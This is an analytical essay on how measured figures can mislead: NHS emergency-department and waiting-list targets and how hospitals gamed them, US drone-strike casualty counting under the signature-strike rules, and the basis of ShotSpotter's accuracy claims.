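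Under NHS England's (2019) rules, the clock starts when the patient arrives and stops when the patient leaves the department for a ward, another hospital or home. A stay meets the target if it lasts no more than four hours. If an ambulance brings the patient, the clock starts when the crew hands the patient over or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever comes first.

In the early 2000s some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The patients waited just as long, but the time in the ambulance didn't count toward the four hours. A waiting ambulance can't answer another call, and Bevan and Hood cite a newspaper report that linked a teenage boy's death to a two-hour ambulance delay. A hospital that follows the 15-minute rule gains little from this tactic.

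Handover delays, which the NHS measures separately, had a similar gap. The standard contract started the clock when the ambulance stopped in the unloading bay. NHS England (2023) acknowledged that the contract's definitions did not cover every kind of wait, and under its guidance for that winter the clock also started when an ambulance stopped in the queue for the bay. In a review described in AACE's *Hospital Handovers*, ambulance services judged that more than eight in ten patients who waited over an hour for handover might have come to some harm, and 9% to severe harm.

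### Trolleys, corridors and minor injuries

Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for anyone who needed emergency admission. Surrey and Sussex Healthcare responded by putting trolleys in hallways and treating them as beds, according to an inspection report that Bevan and Hood cite.

The 12-hour clock also started late, when a doctor decided to admit the patient, so it left out the hours before that decision. RCEM (2022), the professional body for emergency doctors, called this measure misleading and campaigned to count from arrival, which the NHS standard contract began to do in 2022–23. In September 2025, 44,765 people waited more than 12 hours after the decision to admit, according to The Independent. Counting from arrival, about 1.7 million patients waited that long during 2025, or roughly 142,000 a month, by an estimate in the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow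 of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). The count from arrival includes people who never needed a bed, and the NHS hasn't validated the data on waits of over 24 hours.

In May 2026, an average of 2,241 patients waited in A&E corridors in each 24-hour period, and another 669 waited in ward corridors. Moving a patient from an A&E corridor to a ward corridor should stop the four-hour clock, because the patient has left A&E, even though there is still no bed. The move may also be safer when A&E is dangerously full, so it doesn't by itself show that anyone had the target in mind.

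Hospitals can also improve the four-hour figure by changing the mix of patients. In 2025–26 the NHS met the limit for 74.9% of all A&E attendances, but for only 60.9% at the major departments for the most urgent cases. The National Audit Office puts the rate at single-specialty departments and minor injury units at around 96%. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients in its main department and 609 leave in time. If it opens a minor injuries unit that sees 500 more people, 480 of them in time, its combined score rises from 61% to 73%, even though waits in the main department haven't changed. The combined figure isn't false, because the new patients are treated quickly, but it is little use for judging how long someone with chest pains will wait. In 2018 the head of NHS Improvement, which then supervised hospitals, ordered a review of how they reported A&E performance. According to the Nuffield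 Trust's *A&E waiting times*, the reporting of minor units was one of the review's two main subjects.

In May 2019, 14 hospital trusts began testing alternative standards and stopped submitting four-hour figures. An adjusted national series also excluded those trusts from earlier years, back to 2011, so that the figures stayed comparable and the trusts' departure did not look like a change in performance.

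The NHS last met its 95% standard in 2013–14. It has kept the standard, but since 2023 it has set lower interim targets, most recently 85% by 2028–29.

### Spikes just inside the limit

English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found signs that staff had "corrected" response times. Bevan and Hood illustrate this with a graph that spikes at eight minutes and shows few responses just after. If crews were just driving as fast as they could, the graph should slope down unevenly past eight minutes, with no sudden drop. The pattern strongly suggests that someone had changed times of between eight and nine minutes.

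Services could also change which calls counted. The share of emergency calls that they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Regional differences could hardly explain the whole range, and some patients in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases that fit the category.

A&E stays also peaked at four hours, though less sharply. This is weaker evidence of false records, because doctors and nurses have more control over when a patient leaves than ambulance crews have over traffic. A doctor can hurry a blood test or find a bed for a patient who has been there for three hours and fifty minutes. The same peak would appear if staff recorded a stay of 3 hours 58 minutes for a patient who left after 4 hours 20 minutes. Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the periods when the government measured performance.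 The times recorded in those weeks could be accurate and still be a poor guide to the rest of the year.

Nobody systematically audited the data, a gap that Bevan and Hood call an "audit hole". In the studies they collected, between 7% and 33% of organisations had manipulated their figures. They couldn't say how much of the reported improvement was real, and they suggested ministers had little reason to find out.

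### Did the target save lives?

The best evidence that the four-hour target helped patients comes from the same peak. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used a method called bunching. Without a limit, the number of patients leaving A&E should change smoothly with length of stay. Economists can estimate that curve from the stays that the limit is unlikely to have affected, then compare it with the actual numbers near four hours. The excess just before the limit and the shortage just after it indicate how many patients left earlier because of the target, and how much earlier they left. Comparing treatment and deaths in a similar way gives an estimate of how the target affected those patients.

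Among patients whose stay it affected, the target shortened time in A&E by 21 minutes and lowered mortality by 14%. If 50 people in such a group would otherwise have died, about 43 did. The 14% figure does not apply to everyone who came to A&E.

Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them. Some of those admissions may have been a way to stop the clock, but admitting a patient unnecessarily is different from falsifying a record. To find out why mortality fell, Gruber and colleagues compared patients of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding. Deaths fell most where waits fell most, and did not fall more where admissions rose more. In a summary for VoxEU, they acknowledged that this last comparison was not causal.

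The result depends on the smooth curve being right. If patients near the limit differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't see, the estimate would be wrong. But false discharge times are a poor explanation for the result, because recording an earlier time doesn't prevent deaths.

A rougher comparison is with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had the same kind of health service without England's star ratings. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had officially waited more than a year for planned admission to hospital, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. English managers had more reason to manipulate their lists, but they would have had to hide an enormous number of patients to produce the whole difference. Both this comparison and the mortality study suggest that targets improved more than the recorded figures.

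### Expected deaths

Deaths are hard to hide, but hospitals can influence the number they are expected to have. A raw death rate is unfair to a hospital that treats older and sicker people, so statisticians calculate a standardised ratio:

- standardised mortality ratio = 100 × observed deaths ÷ expected deaths

A hospital's standardised mortality ratio compares its actual deaths with the number expected from a statistical model. The model gives each patient a risk of dying, based on age, diagnosis and other recorded details, and the expected deaths are the sum of those risks. A ratio above 100 means more patients died than expected. Brian Jarman, a professor at Imperial College London, developed England's best-known version, the Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio, which the company Dr Foster published from 2001.

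The model adjusted for whether a patient was receiving palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than a cure. This was sensible, because a hospital shouldn't look dangerous for caring for people who came there to die. It also meant that a code entered by the hospital's own staff could raise the hospital's expected number of deaths.

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients and 500 die. In a much simplified model, a patient with a palliative code has a 40% risk of dying and anyone else has a 4% risk. The hospital first codes 100 patients as palliative. It then reviews the same records and adds the code to 200 more.

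| | 100 palliative codes | 300 palliative codes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, palliative | 40 | 120 |
| Expected deaths, others | 396 | 388 |
| Total expected deaths | 436 | 508 |
| Observed deaths | 500 | 500 |
| Ratio | 115 | 98 |

The hospital has gone from 15% more deaths than expected to slightly fewer, with the same care and the same 500 deaths. If the 200 patients were receiving palliative care, 98 is the fairer figure, and the hospital's earlier coding had made it look worse than it was. If every hospital added codes at the same rate, statisticians would eventually lower the risk the model assigns to them, so hospitals benefit mainly when they code more than others do.

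Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the English Midlands, learned in 2007 that its mortality ratio for 2005–06 was 127. Its managers blamed poor coding and set out to improve it. The trust's use of the palliative care code then rose steeply, and its ratio fell. In 2009 the health regulator published a damning report on the trust's emergency care, and a public inquiry later described widespread neglect of patients. The trust may well have had bad records, but blaming them delayed the more important question of how it treated patients. Because the coding changed while the trust was under scrutiny, the lower ratio can't show whether care was improving.

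In 2011 the government introduced another ratio, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator. It includes deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so sending a dying patient home no longer removes the death from the count. It makes no adjustment for palliative care. Without that adjustment, a hospital with many dying patients can look worse than it is, so the NHS publishes the share of deaths with a palliative code alongside the ratio to let readers allow for this. Hospitals can still raise their expected number of deaths by recording more of a patient's other illnesses, whether or not they had under-recorded those illnesses before.

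Surgeons can change their death rates by choosing which patients they operate on. About 2% of patients die in the operations that Bevan and Hood discuss, so a surgeon who performs 100 a year would expect two deaths, and a third death would raise the rate by half. Bevan and Hood report anecdotal evidence that publishing such rates made surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from surgery.

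### Who is still waiting

In 2001 government auditors reported that nine English hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some cases involved junior staff following incorrect procedures, while others looked deliberate. At one hospital, managers met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

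The main list for planned treatment counts "pathways", each running from a referral to the start of treatment, so a person waiting for two treatments usually appears twice. The standard is that 92% of pathways on the list should have lasted no more than 18 weeks, and the government's interim target for March 2026 was 65%.

Lists of this size collect errors, such as patients who have died, recovered or paid for private surgery, and patients who appear twice for the same problem. Hospitals look for these entries through "validation", which means checking whether each entry still belongs on the list. NHS England (2022) argued that validation makes better use of staff time, and required that any change to a patient's pathway be a clinical decision communicated to the patient. The Guardian (2025) reported that in April 2025 the NHS told hospitals to validate their entire lists and removed a cap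 that had limited payments for the work to 5% of a trust's list.

Hospitals received £33 for each additional "clock stop", the event that ends a pathway, above an agreed baseline. The payments totalled £32.5 million in 2025–26, according to *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a collection of questions and answers that Stuart Andrew, a Conservative MP, sent to the statistics regulator. That would pay for about 986,000 clock stops. The health department told MPs that it did not hold a central count of pathways removed through validation, but it estimated that a validation drive from April to June 2025 had produced about 250,000 more removals than the same weeks a year earlier.

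Paying hospitals for removals gives them a reason to look for one kind of error, patients who should not be on the waiting list. As far as the answers to Parliament show, hospitals earned £33 for ending a pathway and nothing for confirming that a patient still needed treatment.

### Unreported removals

Since nobody publishes a count of validated removals, the debate has centred on a related figure. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) gives the formula:

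- unreported removals = list at the start + new pathways − completed pathways − list at the end

If a waiting list starts at 1,000 pathways, 300 join, hospitals report completing 250, and the list ends at 1,000, then 50 pathways were removed without a reported reason. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), about 21.8 million pathways left the national list in 2025–26, and 3.18 million of those removals (15%) were unreported.

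NHS England argues that most of these unreported removals are ordinary. If a hospital records a completed treatment after the monthly deadline, the pathway leaves the list but never enters that month's count of completions. Among 2025 removals with a recorded reason, 49% of the unreported ones and 50% of the reported ones happened because the patient had started treatment. At least 73% of unreported removals involved some hospital activity, compared with at least 87% of reported ones.

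This is reasonable evidence against the idea that hospitals simply deleted three million people. But a reason was available for only 113,000 removals, a small and possibly unrepresentative share, and "activity" can mean an outpatient appointment that led to no treatment. The comparison also raises a question about reported completions, half of which did not end in treatment. A pathway can count as completed because the patient declined treatment, missed an appointment, went back to the GP or died. Hansard's *Waiting Lists* (2026) records Karin Smyth, a health minister, telling MPs that over 85% of removals were "made as a result of patient care", which is defensible only if care includes a decision not to treat.

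A pathway that staff close during validation may also count as completed if they close it before the monthly deadline, or as unreported if they close it later. So the 15% is neither the number of people removed by validation nor an upper limit on that number.

### How much of the fall was treatment?

The waiting list changes by the difference between millions of arrivals and millions of departures, so a small share of removals can account for much of a fall. Sky News calculated that the list had fallen by 330,000 under the Labour government, but would have fallen by only 110,000 if unreported removals had stayed at their level under the Conservatives. NHS England's head of statistics replied that such removals had been around 15% of the total for decades and were lower than before the pandemic.

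Both comparisons are correct, but they use different baselines. Unreported removals averaged 281,000 a month before the pandemic and about 245,000 between April 2023 and March 2025, according to research reported by HSJ, a health service journal. In 2025–26 they averaged 265,000. Sky's baseline is better for explaining why the list has fallen recently, though its calculation doesn't show that the extra removals were wrong. Some of those removed must have been patients whose hospitals were late in recording their treatment.

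Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* reported that, by the government's own comparison, hospitals were completing 55,000 more pathways a month, while removals through validation had risen by only 13,500. The department holds no central count of validated removals, so the 13,500 is probably the rise in unreported removals. If so, some of the 55,000 extra completions could also be removals through validation.

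In March 2026 the NHS reached its target of having 65% of waiting patients within 18 weeks. Experts attributed most of that month's improvement to a record spike in unreported removals from the waiting list, according to HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’*. Evans, a Conservative health spokesman, put the increase at almost 100,000 that month. Removing long waits raises the percentage even if nobody is treated sooner. If 62 of 100 pathways are within 18 weeks, deleting five of the longer waits leaves 62 out of 95, or about 65%. But if those five patients had already had their operations, 65% is the more accurate figure. The timing is suspicious but not conclusive, because hospitals may also tidy their records when the financial year ends in March.

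Following up the patients would settle much of this, but the published data don't allow it. The Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* concluded that outsiders cannot tell what share of unreported removals were completed pathways. When MPs asked about the safeguards against wrongful removal, ministers described them but did not say how many patients hospitals had removed by mistake or later put back.

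The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) found in March that the limited public information did not give users confidence about the scale of unreported removals. In July it told Andrew that the waiting-list statistics still met its code of practice, but did not clearly separate treated patients from those removed without treatment, or show who later rejoined the list. NHS England had by then begun publishing the number of unreported removals, and it planned to study the reasons for them in the summer and autumn of 2026.

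## Signature strikes and who counted as a combatant, 2008 to 2019

In early 2008 the United States began allowing drone operators in Pakistan to attack people without first establishing who they were. In these attacks, which became known as signature strikes, operators looked for behaviour that fitted a pattern, or "signature", such as a convoy that resembled those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run. Newsweek explained that in a "personality" strike, by contrast, operators identified a particular leader before firing.

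Any measure of these strikes' accuracy depends on how many of the dead were combatants, and in a signature strike the attackers did not know the identities of the people they were killing. The published total depended on how officials classified cases that nobody had followed up, as it did with patients who left NHS waiting lists without a reported reason.

### From names to patterns

President George W. Bush loosened the test further in the summer of 2008. An official in his administration described the new test as a sort of "reasonable man" standard: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." Zenko recounts in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* (2012) that when President Barack Obama first heard about signature strikes, the CIA's deputy director told him that the agency could see "a lot of military-age males" linked to terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were.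 Obama replied that this was not good enough, but he let the strikes continue in Pakistan and authorised them in Yemen in April 2012. The CIA renamed them "terrorist attack disruption strikes", while officials publicly described attacks on known individuals.

American military doctrine did not define "military-age male", but soldiers had used the term since the Vietnam War, when the military measured progress by body count. Colin Powell, who served in Vietnam as an Army officer, recalled that helicopter pilots would fire in front of a military-age male who looked suspicious. If he moved, they took this as evidence of hostile intent and fired at him.

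### Men in the strike zone

In May 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless officials had "explicit intelligence posthumously proving them innocent". ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* quotes the passage. According to the *Times*, this way of counting allowed John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, to say in June 2011 that there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year.

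An unnamed official gave ProPublica a narrower account. If the government knew people in a house were making explosives or plotting an attack, it assumed that all the men of fighting age there were involved. The official said the organisations were paranoid, operated in remote places and would not let in anyone they didn't trust. That inference is fair for a bomb workshop but poor for a car or a village street. ProPublica could not establish whether the method applied to all covert strikes or only to the CIA's.

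The inference can fail even when fighters are present. In August 2012 Salem Ahmed bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni cleric, preached against al-Qaeda. Two days later three armed men came to his village and demanded to talk to him. He and his cousin, a policeman, went out to meet them, and American missiles killed both cousins. Unnamed Yemeni officials said all the dead were al-Qaeda fighters, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016). The American government has never said how it classified the two cousins.

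### How being struck becomes evidence

Under the rule reported in 2012, operators attacked a group because its location and behaviour suggested that its members were fighters. Analysts then counted the men as fighters because they had been in that location. This is an extreme form of incorporation bias. If operators attack a convoy of wedding guests because it matches the pattern, analysts record the men in it as combatants. The mistake doesn't lower the measured accuracy of the strikes, and nobody learns that the pattern was a bad one. Only an investigation that proved each man innocent could correct the record.

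An invented example shows how much depends on the number of investigations. A series of strikes kills 100 people: 10 women and children, 60 male fighters and 30 male civilians. The true civilian share is 40%. Investigators examine some of the men, picked at random, and always reach the right answer. Under the reported rule:

- recorded civilians = 10 + 30 × share of men investigated

| Share of the 90 men investigated | Civilian share if other men count as combatants | Civilian share if other men count as civilians |
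|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 13% | 94% |
| 50% | 25% | 70% |
| All | 40% | 40% |

An agency that counts people of unknown status as combatants reports a lower civilian share the less it investigates. Counting them as civilians instead overstates civilian deaths just as badly when investigations are rare. Publishing both figures, or a separate total for people of unknown status, would show readers how much the agency didn't know.

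The choice of which real strikes to investigate is not random either. An American strike in Pakistan destroyed a house and killed two hostages al-Qaeda was holding there, Warren Weinstein, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian. The United States had not known they were inside. Obama apologised publicly, the only time he had done so for a particular CIA strike in Pakistan. By the official's reasoning about people in militants' houses, two unnamed local prisoners would have been counted as combatants.

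### The official figures and the outside counts

On 1 July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, published the first official totals. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers 473 strikes between Obama's inauguration in January 2009 and the end of 2015, excluding those in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It reports that the strikes killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants, so non-combatants made up roughly 2% to 5% of the reported dead.

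*A Meta-Study of Drone Strike Casualties* (Singh, 2013) compared the methods of three organisations that had been keeping their own counts. The Long War Journal, a project of a Washington think tank, used press reports and classed every death as extremist or civilian. New America, another Washington think tank, also used press reports but had a third category, "unknown". It counted people as militants if at least two reports called them that and others used a neutral word such as "people". If a report mentioned "some" civilians and no source gave a number, New America counted a third of that report's victims as civilians or unknown.

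The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, added court papers, leaked documents and its own field investigations. The Bureau's *Our methodology* explains that if only one source said five civilians had died, or if sources disagreed, it recorded "0–5", which raised its maximum count but not its minimum.

The Long War Journal's total comes from its *US government releases data on 'counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities'* (2016). New America's total is the sum of the yearly figures in Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016).

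| Count, 2009 to 2015 | Civilians or non-combatants killed | Places covered |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI | 64–116 | Outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria |
| Long War Journal | 207 | Pakistan and Yemen |
| New America | 216–254 | Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 380–801 | Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya |

The Bureau called the minimum totals for all deaths "strikingly similar", at 2,436 in the official count and 2,753 in its own. The totals differ by 317, and the minimum civilian counts differ by 316. Without the civilians, the official count has 2,372 deaths and the Bureau's has 2,373. If officials had counted the same deaths and simply moved civilians into the combatant column, their non-civilian count should be larger than the Bureau's. The match may be a coincidence, because each minimum adds up low estimates from hundreds of strikes, and the two lists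 of strikes may differ. The totals alone are not enough to show that the rule about military-age men caused the gap. The Long War Journal pointed out that nobody could reconcile the counts without figures for each strike, and the government published none.

Reporters who visited the sites produced stronger evidence against the official range. Associated Press reporters investigated ten strikes in Pakistan and found that they had killed 56 civilians and 138 militants. A strike on a camp at al-Majala in Yemen in December 2009 killed 41 civilians, about half of them children. If the official count includes all 97 civilian deaths from those 11 strikes, its maximum allows only 19 more in the other 462. The Bureau had also collected the names of 213 civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama, nearly twice the official maximum for every country combined. A name doesn't prove that someone was a civilian,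 and the government may have had evidence against some of these people, but to support its maximum it would need such evidence about many of them.

### Labels from anonymous officials

The outside counts were less independent than they appeared. *Counting Drone Strike Deaths* (Grut and Shah, 2012) found that news reports often relied on unnamed Pakistani officials to say who was a militant, and that the reports had no standard definition of the word. The tracking organisations turned these reports into totals, which journalists then quoted, but neither step added a new source of information about the dead.

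Grut and Shah used the reports that the three organisations had cited to recount civilian deaths from the 2011 strikes in Pakistan. They found 72 to 155 reported deaths, including 52 people identified by name. The Bureau had counted 68 to 157, the Long War Journal 30, and New America 3 to 9. New America's figure for 2011 had risen to 57 to 65 by July 2013, and was 49 to 63 in 2016. Singh thought the groups had probably updated their data after the recount. Anyone who used New America's first figure had therefore relied on a serious undercount.

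The outside counts are more persuasive about the trend. New America recorded at least 98 civilian deaths in 2009 and 2 in 2015. The Bureau's count also fell, with only three reported civilian casualties in Pakistan after 2012, including the two hostages. A change in the government's counting rule could not directly lower the outside figures, although the anonymous officials quoted in the press might have become more cautious about admitting civilian deaths. The gap between the outside and official figures also shrank. For 2016, the government reported 53 strikes, 431 to 441 dead combatants and one dead non-combatant, according to Just Security. The Bureau recorded 49 strikes and four to six dead civilians (Purkiss, 2017). The official release of July 2016 had combined seven years in one total, which hid what was probably a real improvement.

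### The government's case

ODNI denied using the rule that the *Times* had reported in 2012. In a footnote, it wrote that it did not count "all military-aged males in the vicinity of a target" as combatants. It also said its range for non-combatant deaths included people whom analysts had too little evidence to call combatants, which is nearly the reverse of the reported rule.

ODNI argued that its numbers were more reliable than the outside counts because its analysts had video from before, during and after a strike, as well as intercepted communications, informants and accounts from local officials. It said they could judge whether a man belonged to an armed group by what he did for it, such as giving or carrying out orders. It also said that terrorist groups planted false stories in the local press, on which outsiders relied. The Long War Journal, whose own figure was much higher, accepted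 that the government's estimate might be right.

This defence is plausible in individual cases, since an intercepted call could reveal that a man whom neighbours described as a shopkeeper was also a commander. But the footnote rules out only that *all* men near a target were counted as combatants. It doesn't specify how many were, or what further evidence analysts required. ODNI said that its review methods had "evolved over time", but not whether analysts had reclassified the deaths from earlier years. Its definition of a non-combatant also excluded anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense", so the count of non-combatants depended partly on whom the government believed it was entitled to kill.

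Even with better sources, the government did not always know who its strikes had killed. A leaked American diplomatic record showed that officials did not know how many civilians had died at al-Majala when General David Petraeus discussed the deaths with Yemen's president. Leaked CIA records identified some of the dead in Pakistan only as "other militants" or "foreign fighters". Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, said of reports that a strike had killed 12 or 15 insurgents, "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks."

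Officials also did not always publish the best estimate they had. After a raid in Yemen in January 2017, the American commander for the region apologised for killing between 4 and 12 civilians. Internal estimates put the number at 16 or more, and researchers who visited the site found 25, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths. The military said the commander had used the best information he had at the time.

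### "Enemy killed in action"

In 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents about Haymaker, an American campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in north-eastern Afghanistan. Each mission targeted a particular person, so these were not signature strikes, and ODNI's figures exclude Afghanistan. But the question of who counted as a combatant also arose for everyone else the strikes killed.

The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describes five months in 2012 when 27 airstrikes killed 155 people. The military recorded all 155 as EKIA, "enemy killed in action". It also recorded 19 "jackpots", its term for killing or capturing the intended target. It calculated a 70% success rate by dividing the 19 jackpots by the 27 airstrikes, regardless of how many other people died. Only 11% or 12% of those killed were the intended targets, depending on whether the 155 included the jackpots.

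Some of the other 136 or more were probably fighters travelling with the target. But according to the intelligence source who leaked the documents, the military labelled a dead man EKIA unless evidence showed that he was not of military age or not an enemy combatant. The source had worked on such missions but was anonymous and openly critical of them, so the claim needs support from the documents.

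One of those documents describes a drone strike in November 2012 that killed a man whom operators believed to be Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The military's summary recorded one enemy killed in action, although confirmation of his identity was still "pending". Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib the day before. NATO may have disguised the drone strike as a joint operation and given the wrong date. But if its announcement was accurate, the drone had killed someone else, whom the military had already recorded as an enemy.

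Ground raids let the military question people instead of presuming who they were. In the same five months, 27 raids captured 61 people and killed two. Thirteen of the raids were jackpots, a success rate of 48%, so the airstrikes looked better by the military's own measure.

### Hitting a target and choosing one

Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Lancaster University, argues that claims about precision confuse two questions: whether a weapon hits what its operators aimed at, and whether they aimed at a legitimate target. Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), maintains that no improvement in the first can make up for uncertainty about the second. The argument can be put as a multiplication:

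- share of strikes that hit a legitimate target = share that hit the chosen target × share of those chosen targets that were legitimate

Suppose missiles hit the chosen target 95% of the time, but only 60% of those targets are legitimate. Then 57% of missiles hit a legitimate target, and perfect accuracy would raise that only to 60%. The strike that killed Weinstein and Lo Porto hit the house its operators had chosen.

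Officials sometimes blurred the distinction between aiming accurately and choosing the right target. In 2012 Brennan argued that perhaps no weapon had ever let the United States "distinguish more effectively" between a terrorist and a civilian, because remotely piloted aircraft could strike a military objective so precisely. He had a point, though, because a drone's crew can watch a house through its camera for hours and wait until children leave. This improves the choice of when and whom to strike as well as the aim.

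People disagree about how much the camera helps. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the American military, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. He partly blamed the camera's narrow view, which he compared to looking through a soda straw. His comparison would show that the type of aircraft made the difference only if the missions were similar. Suchman cites a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that killed 23 unarmed people after a network of crews and analysts watching by video mistook them for a threat. A clearer picture may not prevent such mistakes if viewers already expect to see an enemy.

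Of 3,341 people killed by strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015, the data behind Suchman's main statistic list 52 (1.6%) as high-profile targets, 724 (22%) as civilians or children, and 2,565 (77%) as "other". These figures show that outsiders could not verify who three-quarters of the dead were, so they could not calculate how accurately the United States had chosen its targets. The figures do not establish Suchman's stronger conclusion that the strikes were indiscriminate, because "other" does not mean civilian, and the Bureau, which collected the data, says that most of the dead were alleged militants.

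She extends the argument to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to label objects in drone video with AI, and concludes that such automation "can only" make matters worse. That is too strong, because software that could reliably distinguish a bus from an armed pickup truck would prevent some mistakes. It still couldn't determine whether the truck's driver was a fighter, and if engineers tested it against records that counted dead men as combatants by default, its accuracy score would reflect that assumption. The use of software to choose human targets became a more direct concern with Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza.

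### A civilian in case of doubt

The rule reported in 2012 also conflicts with a presumption in humanitarian law. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol. In 2015 the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty, contained any such presumption. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage an enemy to hide among civilians.

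The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass, described the new rule as a legal duty to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise (Lieber Institute, *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, 2023). *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) reports that, under the revised manual, it is "speculative and insufficient" to treat a man as a target merely because he is of military age. But the manual sets no fixed standard of proof, and commanders may still attack when they have some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions.

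Some military lawyers disliked the change. One wrote in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* that doubt almost always exists in targeting, so a lawyer would have to tell a commander to presume that a target was a civilian but could not say how certain the commander must be to overcome that presumption.

This is a serious objection to applying the presumption before an attack, when waiting for more evidence may put soldiers at risk. It has much less force when analysts count the dead, because they can wait for more evidence and nobody is in danger if they list a man as a civilian or as unknown. The legality of an attack also depends on what the commander knew at the time, so a lawful strike can still kill a civilian, and admitting the death would not by itself be admitting a crime.

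### The end of the annual reports

Obama's July 2016 order required the government to publish, by 1 May each year, the number of strikes outside war zones and the number of combatand non-combatant deaths they caused. Bloomberg News' *Trump cancels report on civilian deaths in drone strikes* (2019) reported that President Donald Trump's administration ignored the deadline in 2018. Trump revoked the requirement on 6 March 2019 in *Executive Order 13862* (2019).

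The administration called the requirement "superfluous" because Congress already made the Pentagon report civilian deaths. The Pentagon's report covered more of the world, including war zones such as Afghanistan. But it left out combatant deaths and strikes by agencies outside the military, such as the CIA, according to Just Security's *Trump's Revocation of Reporting on Lethal Strikes*. Without the number of combatants killed, nobody could calculate what share of the dead the government considered civilians. In its 2026 report, the Pentagon claimed that American strikes on boats had killed no civilians, and government officials called the report a "joke", according to Turse (2026), in *Total Whitewash*.

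## Gunshot detectors and sepsis alerts, 2016 to 2026

Police departments and hospitals buy detectors from companies that also publish the products' accuracy figures. SoundThinking's ShotSpotter detects gunfire. The Epic Sepsis Model uses hospital records to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill. Outside reviewers have scored both products far lower than the companies did. For ShotSpotter, the gap comes mostly from alerts that nobody could confirm. For the sepsis model, it comes from differences in what counts as sepsis and how early a warning has to arrive.

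### From a bang to an alert

When a loud, sudden noise reaches several ShotSpotter sensors, software uses the time and angle at which the sound arrived at each one to calculate where it came from, and filters out noises that clearly aren't gunfire. An employee at a review centre then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave, and confirms or changes the software's classification. If the employee decides it was gunfire, the police get an alert. In New York, which has more than 2,000 sensors, this took an average of 43 seconds in June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller.

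Under company guidance described by AP, reviewers consider whether a sound has the cadence of gunfire, whether it looks on screen like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they feel "100% certainty". SoundThinking argues that human review makes the alerts more accurate. It probably does, since fireworks can trigger the sensors and most detected noises never become alerts. But human review also makes each alert depend on a quick judgment by someone who cannot see the street.

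### Errors that customers can see

SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy for ShotSpotter, but that figure counts only the errors that police customers reported and the company accepted. According to Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), an earlier edition of the audit behind that figure, the company's staff could rule that ShotSpotter had raised a false alert, missed a shooting, wrongly dismissed one, or got a shooting's location wrong by more than 25 metres. They could instead rule that the customer was mistaken, or that ShotSpotter wasn't designed to detect that kind of gunfire, such as shots indoors.

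Edgeworth counted 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and calculated an accuracy of 97.69%. False alerts came to only 0.36%, so more than four-fifths of the recorded errors were shootings that ShotSpotter had missed, dismissed or misplaced. Relying on complaints would produce this imbalance even if false alerts were common, because the police may have a victim or a 911 call to prove that ShotSpotter missed a shooting, but after a false alert they have only an empty street and little basis for a complaint.

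The audit also covered a few accounts that were not expected to give feedback, such as pilot schemes and departing customers. In 2021 there were eight, with 5,288 alerts. Excluding such accounts lowers the three-year accuracy only slightly, to 97.66%, but their inclusion shows that the rule counted an alert as correct even when the customer was not expected to report errors.

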